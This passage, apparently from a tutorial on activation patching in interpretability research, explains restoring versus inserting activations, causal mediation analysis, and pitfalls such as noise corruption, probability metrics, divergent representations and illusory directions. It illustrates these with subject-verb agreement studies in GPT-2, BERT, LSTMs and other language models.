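The two directions can disagree completely. Take two neurons that are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If the model needs both of them to prefer "greets", the logit difference might be $4h_1h_2 - 2$. If either is enough, it might be $4\max(h_1, h_2) - 2$. In both cases it is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. Patching one neuron gives these normalised effects:

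| | Restore a clean value | Insert a corrupted value |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons needed | 0 | 1 |
| Either neuron enough | 1 | 0 |

Restoring tests whether the neuron's clean value alone can bring back the preference when everything else comes from the corrupted sentence. Inserting tests whether the preference survives when only that neuron has the wrong value. Restoring alone will miss neurons that work together, and inserting alone will miss neurons with a backup.

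### What patching finds that ablation does not

Patching a neuron has an effect only if its activation differs between the two sentences and the output responds to that difference. Yao and colleagues report a neuron in layer 14 of pythia-1b whose activation averages −0.06 after singular subjects and 2.88 after plural ones, measured where the model predicts the verb. Patching between a singular and a plural sentence would typically change this neuron's activation by about 2.9.

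We can compare patching with zero ablation on the invented neurons from earlier sections:

| Neuron | Set to zero | Patched | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Effect | Effect | It follows the subject's number, and the verb depends on it |
| B | No effect | No effect | It follows the subject's number, but the verb doesn't depend on it |
| K | Effect | No effect | It has the same value in both runs |
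| G | Effect | No effect | It keeps the gates closed whatever the subject's number |
| P | No effect | Effect | Q makes up for a missing value, but not for an opposite one |

Ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron's normal value, while patching tests whether the neuron carries the difference between "boy" and "boys" to the verb. K and G show that the model can need a neuron even when patching it has no effect. The model doesn't need P, even though P normally carries the subject's number.

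The result of patching also depends on which pair of sentences we compare. Neuron L, which tracks the last noun's number, has the same value in both of our sentences because both end in "cars", so patching it has no effect. To test L, we would compare "the boy near the cars" with "the boy near the car". The correct verb is "greets" in both, so any effect of patching L would show that it carries the number of the wrong noun.

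### Total, direct and indirect effects

Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the drug's effect on the disease passes through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to language models, where a change to the input plays the role of the drug and a neuron plays the role of the aspirin.

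Let $x$ be "the boy near the cars", $x'$ be "the boys near the cars", and $h$ and $h'$ be the neuron's values on them. Written in logit differences, the three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= \mathrm{LD}(x') - \mathrm{LD}(x) \\
\text{indirect} &= \mathrm{LD}(x;\ \mathrm{do}(h_k = h')) - \mathrm{LD}(x) \\
\text{direct} &= \mathrm{LD}(x';\ \mathrm{do}(h_k = h)) - \mathrm{LD}(x)
\end{aligned}$$

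We measure the indirect effect by keeping the sentence and changing only the neuron, which is the same as inserting a corrupted value. We measure the direct effect by changing the sentence but holding the neuron at its original value. Rushing and Nanda's work on self-repair used "direct effect" differently, to mean a component's own contribution to a logit.

With the numbers above, the total effect is −5.0, the indirect effect is −1.0 and the direct effect is −0.5 − 3.0 = −3.5. The indirect and direct effects add up to −4.5 rather than −5.0 because the neuron's influence depends on the surrounding sentence. Restoring the clean value raised the logit difference by 1.5, which is the difference between the direct and total effects. The two directions of patching therefore produce effects of the same size only if the indirect and direct effects add up to the total.

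Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in five sizes of GPT-2. In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They measured each effect as a proportional change in this ratio, so replacing "nurse" with "man" had a total effect of about 93. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set individual neurons at that position to the values they had for "man". Their neurons are coordinates of each layer's output vector, which we call residual stream coordinates.

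In GPT-2 small, patching the most influential 4% of these coordinates together had as large an effect as patching all of them. Patching all the coordinates together had an effect of 112.3, but the effects of patching each one separately added up to only 4.0. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons reinforce one another.

That conclusion depends on the measure. Suppose 470 neurons each add 0.01 to the logarithm of the ratio, with no interaction between them. Each has a proportional effect of about 0.01, for a sum of 4.7, but together they multiply the ratio by $e^{4.7}$, for an effect of about 109. The published figures are close to these, though the comparison is rough because the figures are averages over many sentences and each residual stream coordinate is counted again at every layer. Contributions that add up in the logits could still explain most of the gap between the summed and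 joint effects.

Changing "nurse" to "man" also changes more than gender, since "man" doesn't name a profession. "Boy" and "boys" make a cleaner pair.

### Agreement in GPT-2

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to subject-verb agreement. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, along with two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They extended the templates of Lakretz and colleagues to six types of sentence, with 300 sentence openings for each:

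- the verb directly after its subject ("the athlete confuses")
- a subject and verb inside a relative clause ("the friend that the lawyers like")
- one adverb between subject and verb
- two adverbs between them
- a phrase such as "behind the cars" between them
- a relative clause between them ("the farmer that the parents love confuses")

They changed the subject's number and inserted the resulting activations into the original run, one residual stream coordinate at a time. Like Vig and colleagues, they measured the proportional change in a ratio, in this case the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the average total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000. On a single sentence, effects of that size would change the logit difference by 6.9 and 8.5, respectively. Adverbs increased the total effect, while phrases with an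 interfering noun reduced it.

The location of the indirect effects depended on whether anything separated the subject from its verb. When they were adjacent, the effects of the most influential 5% of coordinates grew from layer to layer, up to the last layers. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero at the top. GPT-2 with random weights showed neither pattern. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as evidence of two mechanisms for agreement, much like the short-range and long-range units in the LSTM of Lakretz and colleagues.

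Part of the contrast may come from the position of the patch. Vig and colleagues patched at the word they had changed, and Finlayson and colleagues followed their approach. In "the athlete confuses", GPT-2 predicts the verb at "athlete", so changing an activation in the last layer there can change the prediction. In "the kids gently admire", it predicts the verb at "gently", and changing an activation in the last layer at "kids" can't affect that prediction. If the patches were at the subject, the last-layer effect in sentences like the second had to be zero, whatever mechanism GPT-2 uses.

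XLNet showed the same pattern for all six sentence types, with effects near zero in the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that XLNet learned one mechanism because its training presents words in many orders. But XLNet also predicts each word at that word's own position instead of at the previous word. It therefore never predicts the verb at the subject's position, and this alone could explain why sentences with the verb right after the subject showed the same pattern as the others.

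Larger versions of GPT-2 had lower peaks, spread over more layers. Similar sentence types also tended to share more of their influential coordinates. Finlayson and colleagues present the layer where this overlap most closely matched linguistic similarity (layer 21 of 24 for GPT-2 medium), so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

Patching attention heads gave no consistent results, and for most sentence types the heads' effects added up to nearly zero. This may be because of what was patched. Vig and colleagues had replaced a head's attention weights, which determine the positions it reads from. A head that copies the subject's number may read from the same position after "boy" and "boys", so swapping its attention weights would change nothing even if the model depends on that head. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) avoids this problem by patching the heads' outputs, and compares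 languages by how similarly the effects are distributed over the heads.

### Singular and plural

GPT-2 preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones in every type of sentence. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that plural verbs may be GPT-2's default. They cite *Analysing Neural Language Models* for a similar default in LSTMs, but that study found a singular default.

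*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that patching gave different results for singular and plural in all three models it tested. It interprets this as evidence that the singular is the unmarked number for nouns, the default unless something signals a plural. The two proposals may be compatible, because one is about verbs and the other is about nouns. A model could favour "greet", the more common verb form, and still treat nouns as singular by default.

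### Agreement in five languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the experiment in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They tested multilingual BERT, a separate BERT-type model for each language, and XGLM, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right like GPT-2. In some sentences the verb directly followed the subject, and in others a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated them.

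Mueller and colleagues again found one pattern across the layers when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when they were separated, in every language. The BERT models predict the verb at a mask token that stands in for it, so they never make the prediction at the subject. The position of the patch therefore can't fully explain the two patterns, at least in these models. They leave open whether the patterns reflect two mechanisms or one mechanism whose result the model uses in different ways.

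To test whether different types of sentences depend on the same neurons, the researchers compared the 30 residual stream coordinates with the largest indirect effects for each type. A BERT model has 9,984 of these coordinates across all layers, so two random sets of 30 would share at least one only about 8.6% of the time. The sets for different sentence types in the same language overlapped far more than expected by chance. They barely overlapped with the coordinates that mattered for completing common word pairs such as "coaxial cable", or for matching objects with typical properties, such as apples with "red". The agreement coordinates evidently do more than track words that often occur together. These comparisons don't show whether the same coordinates also matter for other kinds of grammar.

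The sets overlapped less between languages. In XGLM, the English and French sets overlapped more than chance would predict for all sentence types. In multilingual BERT, they did so only when both sentences separated the subject from the verb, at least one of them with a prepositional phrase. Even in XGLM, most of the influential coordinates were specific to one language. Matching sentence types also shared no more coordinates across languages than different types did, which suggests that the shared coordinates carry number in a fairly general way.

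Mueller and colleagues then patched the most influential coordinates together, adding more until they had patched them all. These are the results for English sentences with adjacent subjects and verbs:

| Model | Share needed to match the total effect | Share with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| XGLM | 4.5% | 16.5% |

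Patching some of the coordinates changed the verb preference more than patching all of them, because the others favoured the wrong verb. In multilingual BERT, the total effect was close to zero, but the largest effect of a selected group was about 340. The model's 1.0% in the first column therefore means very little. Mueller and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's answers can underestimate how sensitive its neurons are to agreement. That is plausible, but patching a selected group combines the most helpful values from one sentence with the remaining values from another. Neither sentence produces that combination, so the largest effect may exaggerate what the model does with ordinary text.

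Yao and colleagues found opposing neurons by ablation, which doesn't have this particular problem. In pythia-1b, they identified five MLP neurons that push the model towards the wrong verb. Setting any one of them to its mean activation increased the model's preference for the correct verb by 2.7% to 7.0%, and setting all five to their means increased it by 24.7%, from 3.48 to about 4.34.

### Patching a recurrent model

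In an LSTM, patching the hidden state $h$ leaves the cell state $C$ unchanged, so which one we patch matters as much as it does for ablation at a single word. If we patch only the $h$ of a unit like 988 at "near" in "the boys near the cars", the unit still stores no singular value for the verb, unless the patch also changes its gates. If we patch $C$ instead, the unit stores the singular value from that word on.

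If we patch both vectors in every layer just after the subject, the model's entire memory comes from the clean run. The remaining words are the same in both sentences, so the rest of the run must match the clean run, and the normalised effect must be exactly 1. This is a good way to check a patching program. Patching all of $h$ but none of $C$ would show how much information about the subject's number reaches the verb through the hidden state alone.

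The earliest intervention on agreement in an LSTM changed both vectors, although it didn't copy values from another sentence. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used the same English LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues later studied. They trained four probes to predict the verb's number, one for each vector in each layer. On sentences where the LSTM would choose the wrong verb, the probes were less accurate from the subject onwards, before any interfering noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the model just after the subject and adjusted each vector $s$ to reduce the probe's error $E$:

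$$s \leftarrow s - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial s}$$

They then let the model read the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions made by swapping in random words of the same grammatical type. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the gain there was three more correct answers. The 369 nonsense sentences provide more evidence, with 18 more correct answers.

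The adjustment relied on the correct answer, so it tests the model's mechanism but can't be used to improve its grammar on new text. The result is still evidence that the LSTM uses some of the information the probes read, since a small change at the subject affected the verb several words later. Comparing the adjustment with random changes of the same size would test whether its direction mattered. The method also changes many units slightly, so it can't identify which ones the model relies on.

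De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, searched the same LSTM for a small set of units that could reverse its choice of verb. They replaced the hidden state $h$ with

$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) \circ h + m \circ b$$

Each entry of the mask $m$ is 0 or 1 and determines whether a unit keeps its own value or takes one from $b$. The method learns both vectors by gradient descent. The objective is to make the other verb form more probable while limiting the number of units changed, and it can also include a penalty for changes to the model's predictions for other words. During training, the mask's entries can take values between 0 and 1, because gradient descent can't adjust a variable that has only two possible values.

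De Cao and colleagues made the replacement either at the subject only or at every word. With the penalty for changing other predictions, they obtained these averages:

| Replacement | Verb choices reversed | Units changed | Change in predictions (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the subject | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 |
| At every word | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 |

With interventions at every word, the search selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. This is good independent support for the ablation results of Lakretz and colleagues, because the search could choose any of the 1,300 units. The search also selected units 79 and 498 in every run, though the ablation study had not singled them out.

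When De Cao and colleagues intervened only at the subject, the most frequent units were all in the first layer, and neither 776 nor 988 appeared. They suggest that the first-layer units start the process by which the model stores number elsewhere. Units 776 and 988 may be absent because the equation for $\hat{h}$ replaces hidden states but not cell states ($C$), so replacing a value at one word can't directly overwrite the number that these two units have stored. The search would probably have to include $C$ to find them at a single word.

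Reversing the verb's number with a learned value is also weaker evidence than reversing it with a value from another sentence. For both units 776 and 988, one of the two learned values was −1.00, which an LSTM's hidden state can approach but never reach. A unit might control the verb at such an extreme value but contribute much less at its usual values.

The Hindi-Urdu study by Ozaki and colleagues is a more recent example of intervening on an LSTM. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) patches looped transformers, which send their activations through the same layers several times. It replaces the whole residual stream at one position with the residual stream from another pass, input or position. Because the recurrence is over passes rather than words as in an LSTM, these experiments test what the model has computed by a given pass, not what it remembers from earlier in the sentence.

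Mamba is a state-space model, a newer kind of recurrent language model whose state at each word combines information from all the words before it. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained probes on the states and outputs of a 130-million-parameter version. We could test whether Mamba also uses its state for agreement by replacing the state after "boy" with the state after "boys" and running the model on the rest of the sentence, as with an LSTM.

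### Scoring every neuron at once

Patching every MLP neuron in pythia-1b at one position takes 131,072 runs for a single pair of sentences. A first-order approximation, often called attribution patching, estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives gradients during training. If the neuron has the value $h_k$ on the current sentence $x$ and $h_k'$ on the other one, then

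$$\mathrm{LD}(x;\ \mathrm{do}(h_k = h_k')) - \mathrm{LD}(x) \approx (h_k' - h_k)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial h_k}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation moves away from its current value. If a neuron is at 0.4 after "boy" and 2.0 after "boys", and the derivative is −0.7, the estimated effect is the difference in activation times the derivative, or 1.6 × (−0.7) = −1.12. The true effect might be −1.0, as in our example. The two factors correspond to the two conditions for an effect. The difference in activation is zero for neuron K, and the derivative is zero for neuron B.

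The estimate assumes that the derivative is constant from $h_k$ to $h_k'$, which is false for neuron P. The logit difference in that example was $2\,\mathrm{clip}(h_P + h_Q)$, with both neurons at 1 after a singular subject. Their sum is 2, well past the point where clipping begins, so a small change in P has no effect and the derivative is zero. The estimated effect is therefore zero, but changing P to its plural value of −1 lowers the logit difference by 2.

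Averaging the derivative along the path corrects this. As P moves from 1 to −1, the sum falls from 2 to 0. The derivative is 0 for the first half of the path and 2 for the second half, so its average is 1, and the estimate becomes −2 × 1 = −2, the true effect. Niu and colleagues averaged gradients the same way when looking for determiner neurons in BERT, but started the path from zero instead of the value on another sentence.

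Calculating a separate path for each neuron would bring back the computation that the approximation was meant to avoid. Researchers can instead move all the activations together in a few steps and use the same gradients for every neuron, but this only estimates the effect of patching each neuron alone. The scores are useful for narrowing thousands of neurons down to a short list, which researchers can then patch one by one and in groups.

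## When does activation patching mislead?

The result of a patch depends on the neuron, but also on which input supplies the new value, which of the two runs receives it, how we measure the output, and whether the model ever produces the resulting combination of activations without a patch.

### The pair of inputs fixes the question

If the two inputs differ in more than the subject's number, an effect may come from the other difference. Here are four possible partners for "the boy near the cars":

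| Partner | What differs | Correct verb | What an effect shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the cars | The subject's number | Changes | The neuron carries the subject's number |
| the girl near the cars | The subject's identity | Stays the same | The neuron carries something else about the subject that affects the verb |
| the girls near the cars | Both | Changes | Either of the above |
| the boy near the car | The last noun's number | Stays the same | The neuron carries the number of the wrong noun |

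Patching from "the girl" is a good control for patching from "the boys". If it shifts the verb just as much, the neuron isn't specific to number.

Sentence length causes a similar problem. Suppose the tokenizer encodes "athlete" as one token but "athletes" as two. Every later word in the plural sentence is then one position later, so patching the third position replaces the activation at "near" with one from the ending "s". Matching the words by hand doesn't fully solve this, because a transformer's activations can also depend on position. Nouns whose singular and plural have the same number of tokens are safer.

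Activation patching can't find components that respond only to what the two inputs share. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not those that make the model name a country. Likewise, patching between "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the cars" won't find the neurons that make the model predict a verb, because both phrases need one next.

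Zhang and Nanda found that even a small change to the pair of prompts can hide important components. They tested GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, in which a sentence mentions Mary and John, then John again, and the correct answer is "Mary". When they corrupted only the second "John", patching found at most one of the three main name mover heads, which copy the correct name. When they corrupted the first mention of both names instead, almost every version of the method found all three.

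Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring a model with pairs of inputs that differ only slightly, because these show what each component tracks. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend using a wide range of inputs. For subject-verb agreement, that would mean starting with pairs like "boy" and "boys" and then varying the nouns, the interfering phrase and the verb.

### Noise or another word

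Some researchers make the corrupted run by adding random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of using a second sentence. Zhang and Nanda compared this with token replacement, which swaps the key words for related ones, such as replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's word vectors.

One study corrupted 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, using either noise or token replacement, then restored the activations of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. For other group sizes too, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

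The two methods also found different attention heads in the name task. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. These are the results when they measured the probability of the correct name:

| Role of the heads | Found with token replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct name | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Detect a repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
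| Steer the copying heads away from the repeated name | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Lower the correct name's score | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Continue repeated patterns | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads in the known circuit, but the methods did not find the same six. A researcher who used only one method would have missed more than half of the circuit.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation as well as removing information. The copying heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention on ordinary sentences, but with noise they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Token replacement only swapped the names' roles. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer the copying heads, the normalised effect was 1.04 with token replacement but 0.49 with noise, so something else in the noisy run was still wrong. They call this evidence tentative.

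Later work supports the caution. Li and Janson's 2024 comparison, described earlier, also found a larger effect for the middle layers of GPT-2 XL with noise than with another method, although they restored attention layers and the other method used a fitted constant. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer a second sentence to noise, but their support is less independent because Nanda co-wrote both papers. These comparisons covered heads and whole layers, so they don't measure how much noise would change a ranking of single neurons for agreement.

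### Probability and logit difference

Activation patching can locate an effect at different tokens depending on how the output is measured. In the GPT-2 XL experiment with token replacement, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference. Judged by probability, the model appears to retrieve the fact mostly at the last token, but judged by logit difference, it appears to use the middle tokens almost as much.

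Changes in probability can exaggerate a neuron's effect because probability isn't proportional to the logits. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the logit difference between "greets" and "greet", and consider only those two words. The probability of "greets" rises by about 1.6 percentage points if the difference goes from −6 to −4, but by about 46 points if it goes from −1 to 1.

Probability can also miss components that favour the wrong answer. In the name task, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads that lower the correct name's score had an effect of −0.022, too small to reach the threshold of −0.027. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the starting probability was 0.0005 and this measure missed both heads, but the logit difference still detected them. A low starting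 probability could also hide neurons like the five in pythia-1b that favour the wrong verb.

For these reasons, both Zhang and Nanda and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can reward a patch that simply damages the model. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 3.0 in the clean run and −2.0 in the corrupted run. A patch that destroyed all preference between the verbs would bring the corrupted run to 0, for a normalised effect of

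$$\frac{0 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = 0.4$$

This is larger than the 0.3 from the neuron in that example, even though the patch restored no information about the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the score of each answer separately. If "greet" becomes less probable but "greets" doesn't become more probable, damage is a likely explanation. Another check is to patch into "the boys near the cars" from "the girls near the cars". Both subjects are plural, so patching a neuron that carries only number should have no effect, but a damaging patch may still have one.

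### Why the two directions disagree

As the earlier two-neuron examples showed, restoring a clean value misses neurons that are needed together, and inserting a corrupted value misses neurons that can replace each other. To see why the two results mirror each other, suppose the preference depends on only two neurons, and write 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one. Restoring neuron 1 in the corrupted run creates the state (1, 0). Inserting the corrupted value of neuron 2 in the clean run creates exactly the same state. The normalised effects must therefore satisfy

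$$e_{\text{insert}}(2) = 1 - e_{\text{restore}}(1)$$

The effects of restoring neuron 1 and corrupting neuron 2 must sum to the full effect, so if one patch has no effect, the other has the full effect. Restoring a neuron and corrupting it have equal effects when the two neurons' contributions add. With a logit difference of $2h_1 + 2h_2 - 2$, patching either neuron alone, in either direction, has an effect of 0.5.

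Restoring clean values can also hide the early steps of a computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". If the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Restoring only the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Inserting corrupted values instead identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

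In an agreement experiment, restoring activations might likewise find a late neuron that passes the subject's number to the verb scores but miss the neurons that first detected that number. Path patching can help trace the earlier steps. It lets a patched value reach only one chosen later component, so it can show whether an earlier neuron acts directly on the late one.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a preprint, proposes combining the components found in the two directions, so that a circuit includes neurons that are needed together and neurons that can replace one another. This is a sensible default, but patching neurons one at a time can still miss some in both directions. Suppose the model outputs "greets" whenever at least two of three neurons have their singular values. Restoring one neuron leaves the other two at their plural values, so the model still outputs "greet". Corrupting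 one leaves the other two at their singular values, so the model still outputs "greets". All three neurons therefore score 0 in both directions, and only patching them in pairs reveals them.

### States the model never reaches

A patched value comes from a real input, so it stays within the neuron's natural range, but its combination with other neurons' values may be one that no real input produces. The invented neurons P and Q from earlier are both 1 after singular subjects and both −1 after plural ones. Patching only P from a plural input into a singular one sets P to −1 while Q stays at 1, a combination that neither kind of subject produces.

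Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such off-distribution states divergent representations. They show that patching single coordinates will eventually produce them in most cases. Suppose two neurons' activations on one class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes.

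Grant and colleagues also found divergence in practice with three other interventions: shifting activations by the difference between two means, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned combinations of activations. Each intervention produced states that differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural states differed from each other. Their evidence about single neurons comes from the mathematical argument.

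Divergence is harmless if the later computation ignores it. A layer with weights $W$ turns the activations $h$ into $Wh$. If a patch adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

and everything after that layer stays the same. (Mathematicians call the set of all such vectors the null space of $W$.) Divergence can also be harmless when only the sign of an activation matters, because the model treats 0.2 and 3 alike.

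Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the model that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind. They built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Two inputs belong to class A and two to class B. They then shifted the class B inputs by the difference between the two classes' means:

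| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts produce the expected answer, A, but the first does so through unit 3, which is never active on an ordinary input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would think the first shift confirmed how the network normally recognises class A.

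A hidden pathway may also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third possible answer, C, whose score also depends on a separate context value. The first shifted input still gave A when that value was below 0.75, but it gave C when the value was between 0.75 and 1, a range where no ordinary input gives C. Testing the patch in only one context would have missed this change.

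Whether divergence is a problem depends on the claim. If we patch P alone and the model loses its preference, we can conclude that its later layers respond to P, but the model may never be undecided in this way on real sentences.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues use an extra training objective for methods that learn which combination of activations to swap. For each patched state $\hat{h}$, they average natural states that have the features the patched state is supposed to have. They call this average $h_{\text{CL}}$ and minimise

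$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

The first term penalises distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this objective a small weight reduced divergence without making the swaps less successful. On artificial data, it reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned swaps worked better on classes outside their training data.

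These results are encouraging, but the objective reduces all divergence, harmful or not, and doesn't guarantee that a hidden pathway stays off. The average of several natural states may be unnatural. In the small network above, the average of the two class A inputs has a sum of 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

The remedy also does little for single-neuron patching, where the choice of neuron is fixed and there is no combination to learn. Two other suggestions from Grant and colleagues do apply. We can report how far the patched states are from natural ones, ignoring differences that don't affect later layers, and we can repeat the patch in different contexts. For P, we could also patch Q at the same time to restore a natural combination.

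### Directions that switch on a dormant pathway

Instead of patching a neuron, researchers can patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h$ and $h'$ are the activations on the current input and the other one, the patch is

$$h \leftarrow h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\, v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the model's answer as desired. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work without revealing how the model normally produces its answer.

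Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit varies but has no effect. The second would have an effect but never varies. The third carries the signal. Suppose the current input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5:

| Patched | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
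| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching $h_3$, even though it leaves $h_3$ unchanged. The inputs give different values of $h_1$, and patching along the direction adds half of that difference to $h_2$, which then affects the output for the first time.

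Transformers have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but an output vector with 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task to find a direction that represents which name comes first. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, where 100% means no preference is left and more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name:

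| Location | Whole activation vector | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

When Makelov and colleagues patched the learned direction in the MLP layer, the effect was large, but most of it vanished when they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output. Patching the whole layer even slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the three main copying heads can't read made little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and checking by other means how the model uses them.

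Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the test for a disconnected part also rejects good explanations. They applied it to $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and preserves only 20% of the original effect.

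That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. If we rescale the remainder to $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, the patch adds 1.6 to $h_2$ and 0.8 to $h_3$, and the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote, but expect it to weaken the effect further. The test still doesn't rule out the misleading direction, which has the same rescaled remainder and so passes too. With only one output number, any direction that affects the output will pass, so we can't judge from the toy network how well the test works in a real model.

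Wu and colleagues also doubted the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the learned MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they consider a null result. They point out that a patch can remove a large percentage of the model's preference while changing little. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about 50% of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. This is a fair warning about small preferences, but the average logit difference in this task was about 3.5, so removing nearly half of it is a real change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer.

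When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got similar results. Patching the best direction in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for the best direction in the MLP layer. Both groups therefore agree that the MLP layer contributes little to this task. But Makelov and colleagues call a working direction inside it an illusion, while Wu and colleagues regard directions of this kind as real facts about how the network represents information. The strongest evidence that it is an illusion is that Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch evidently doesn't show that training put the feature there.

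The dispute matters little for patching a single neuron. A dormant pathway of this kind needs one unit whose activation differs between the inputs and another that affects the output. Patching one MLP neuron changes the layer's output by $(h_k' - h_k)\,v_k$, where $v_k$ is the neuron's output vector, so the difference and the effect both come from that neuron. In the toy network, patching each of the three units alone gave the right result.

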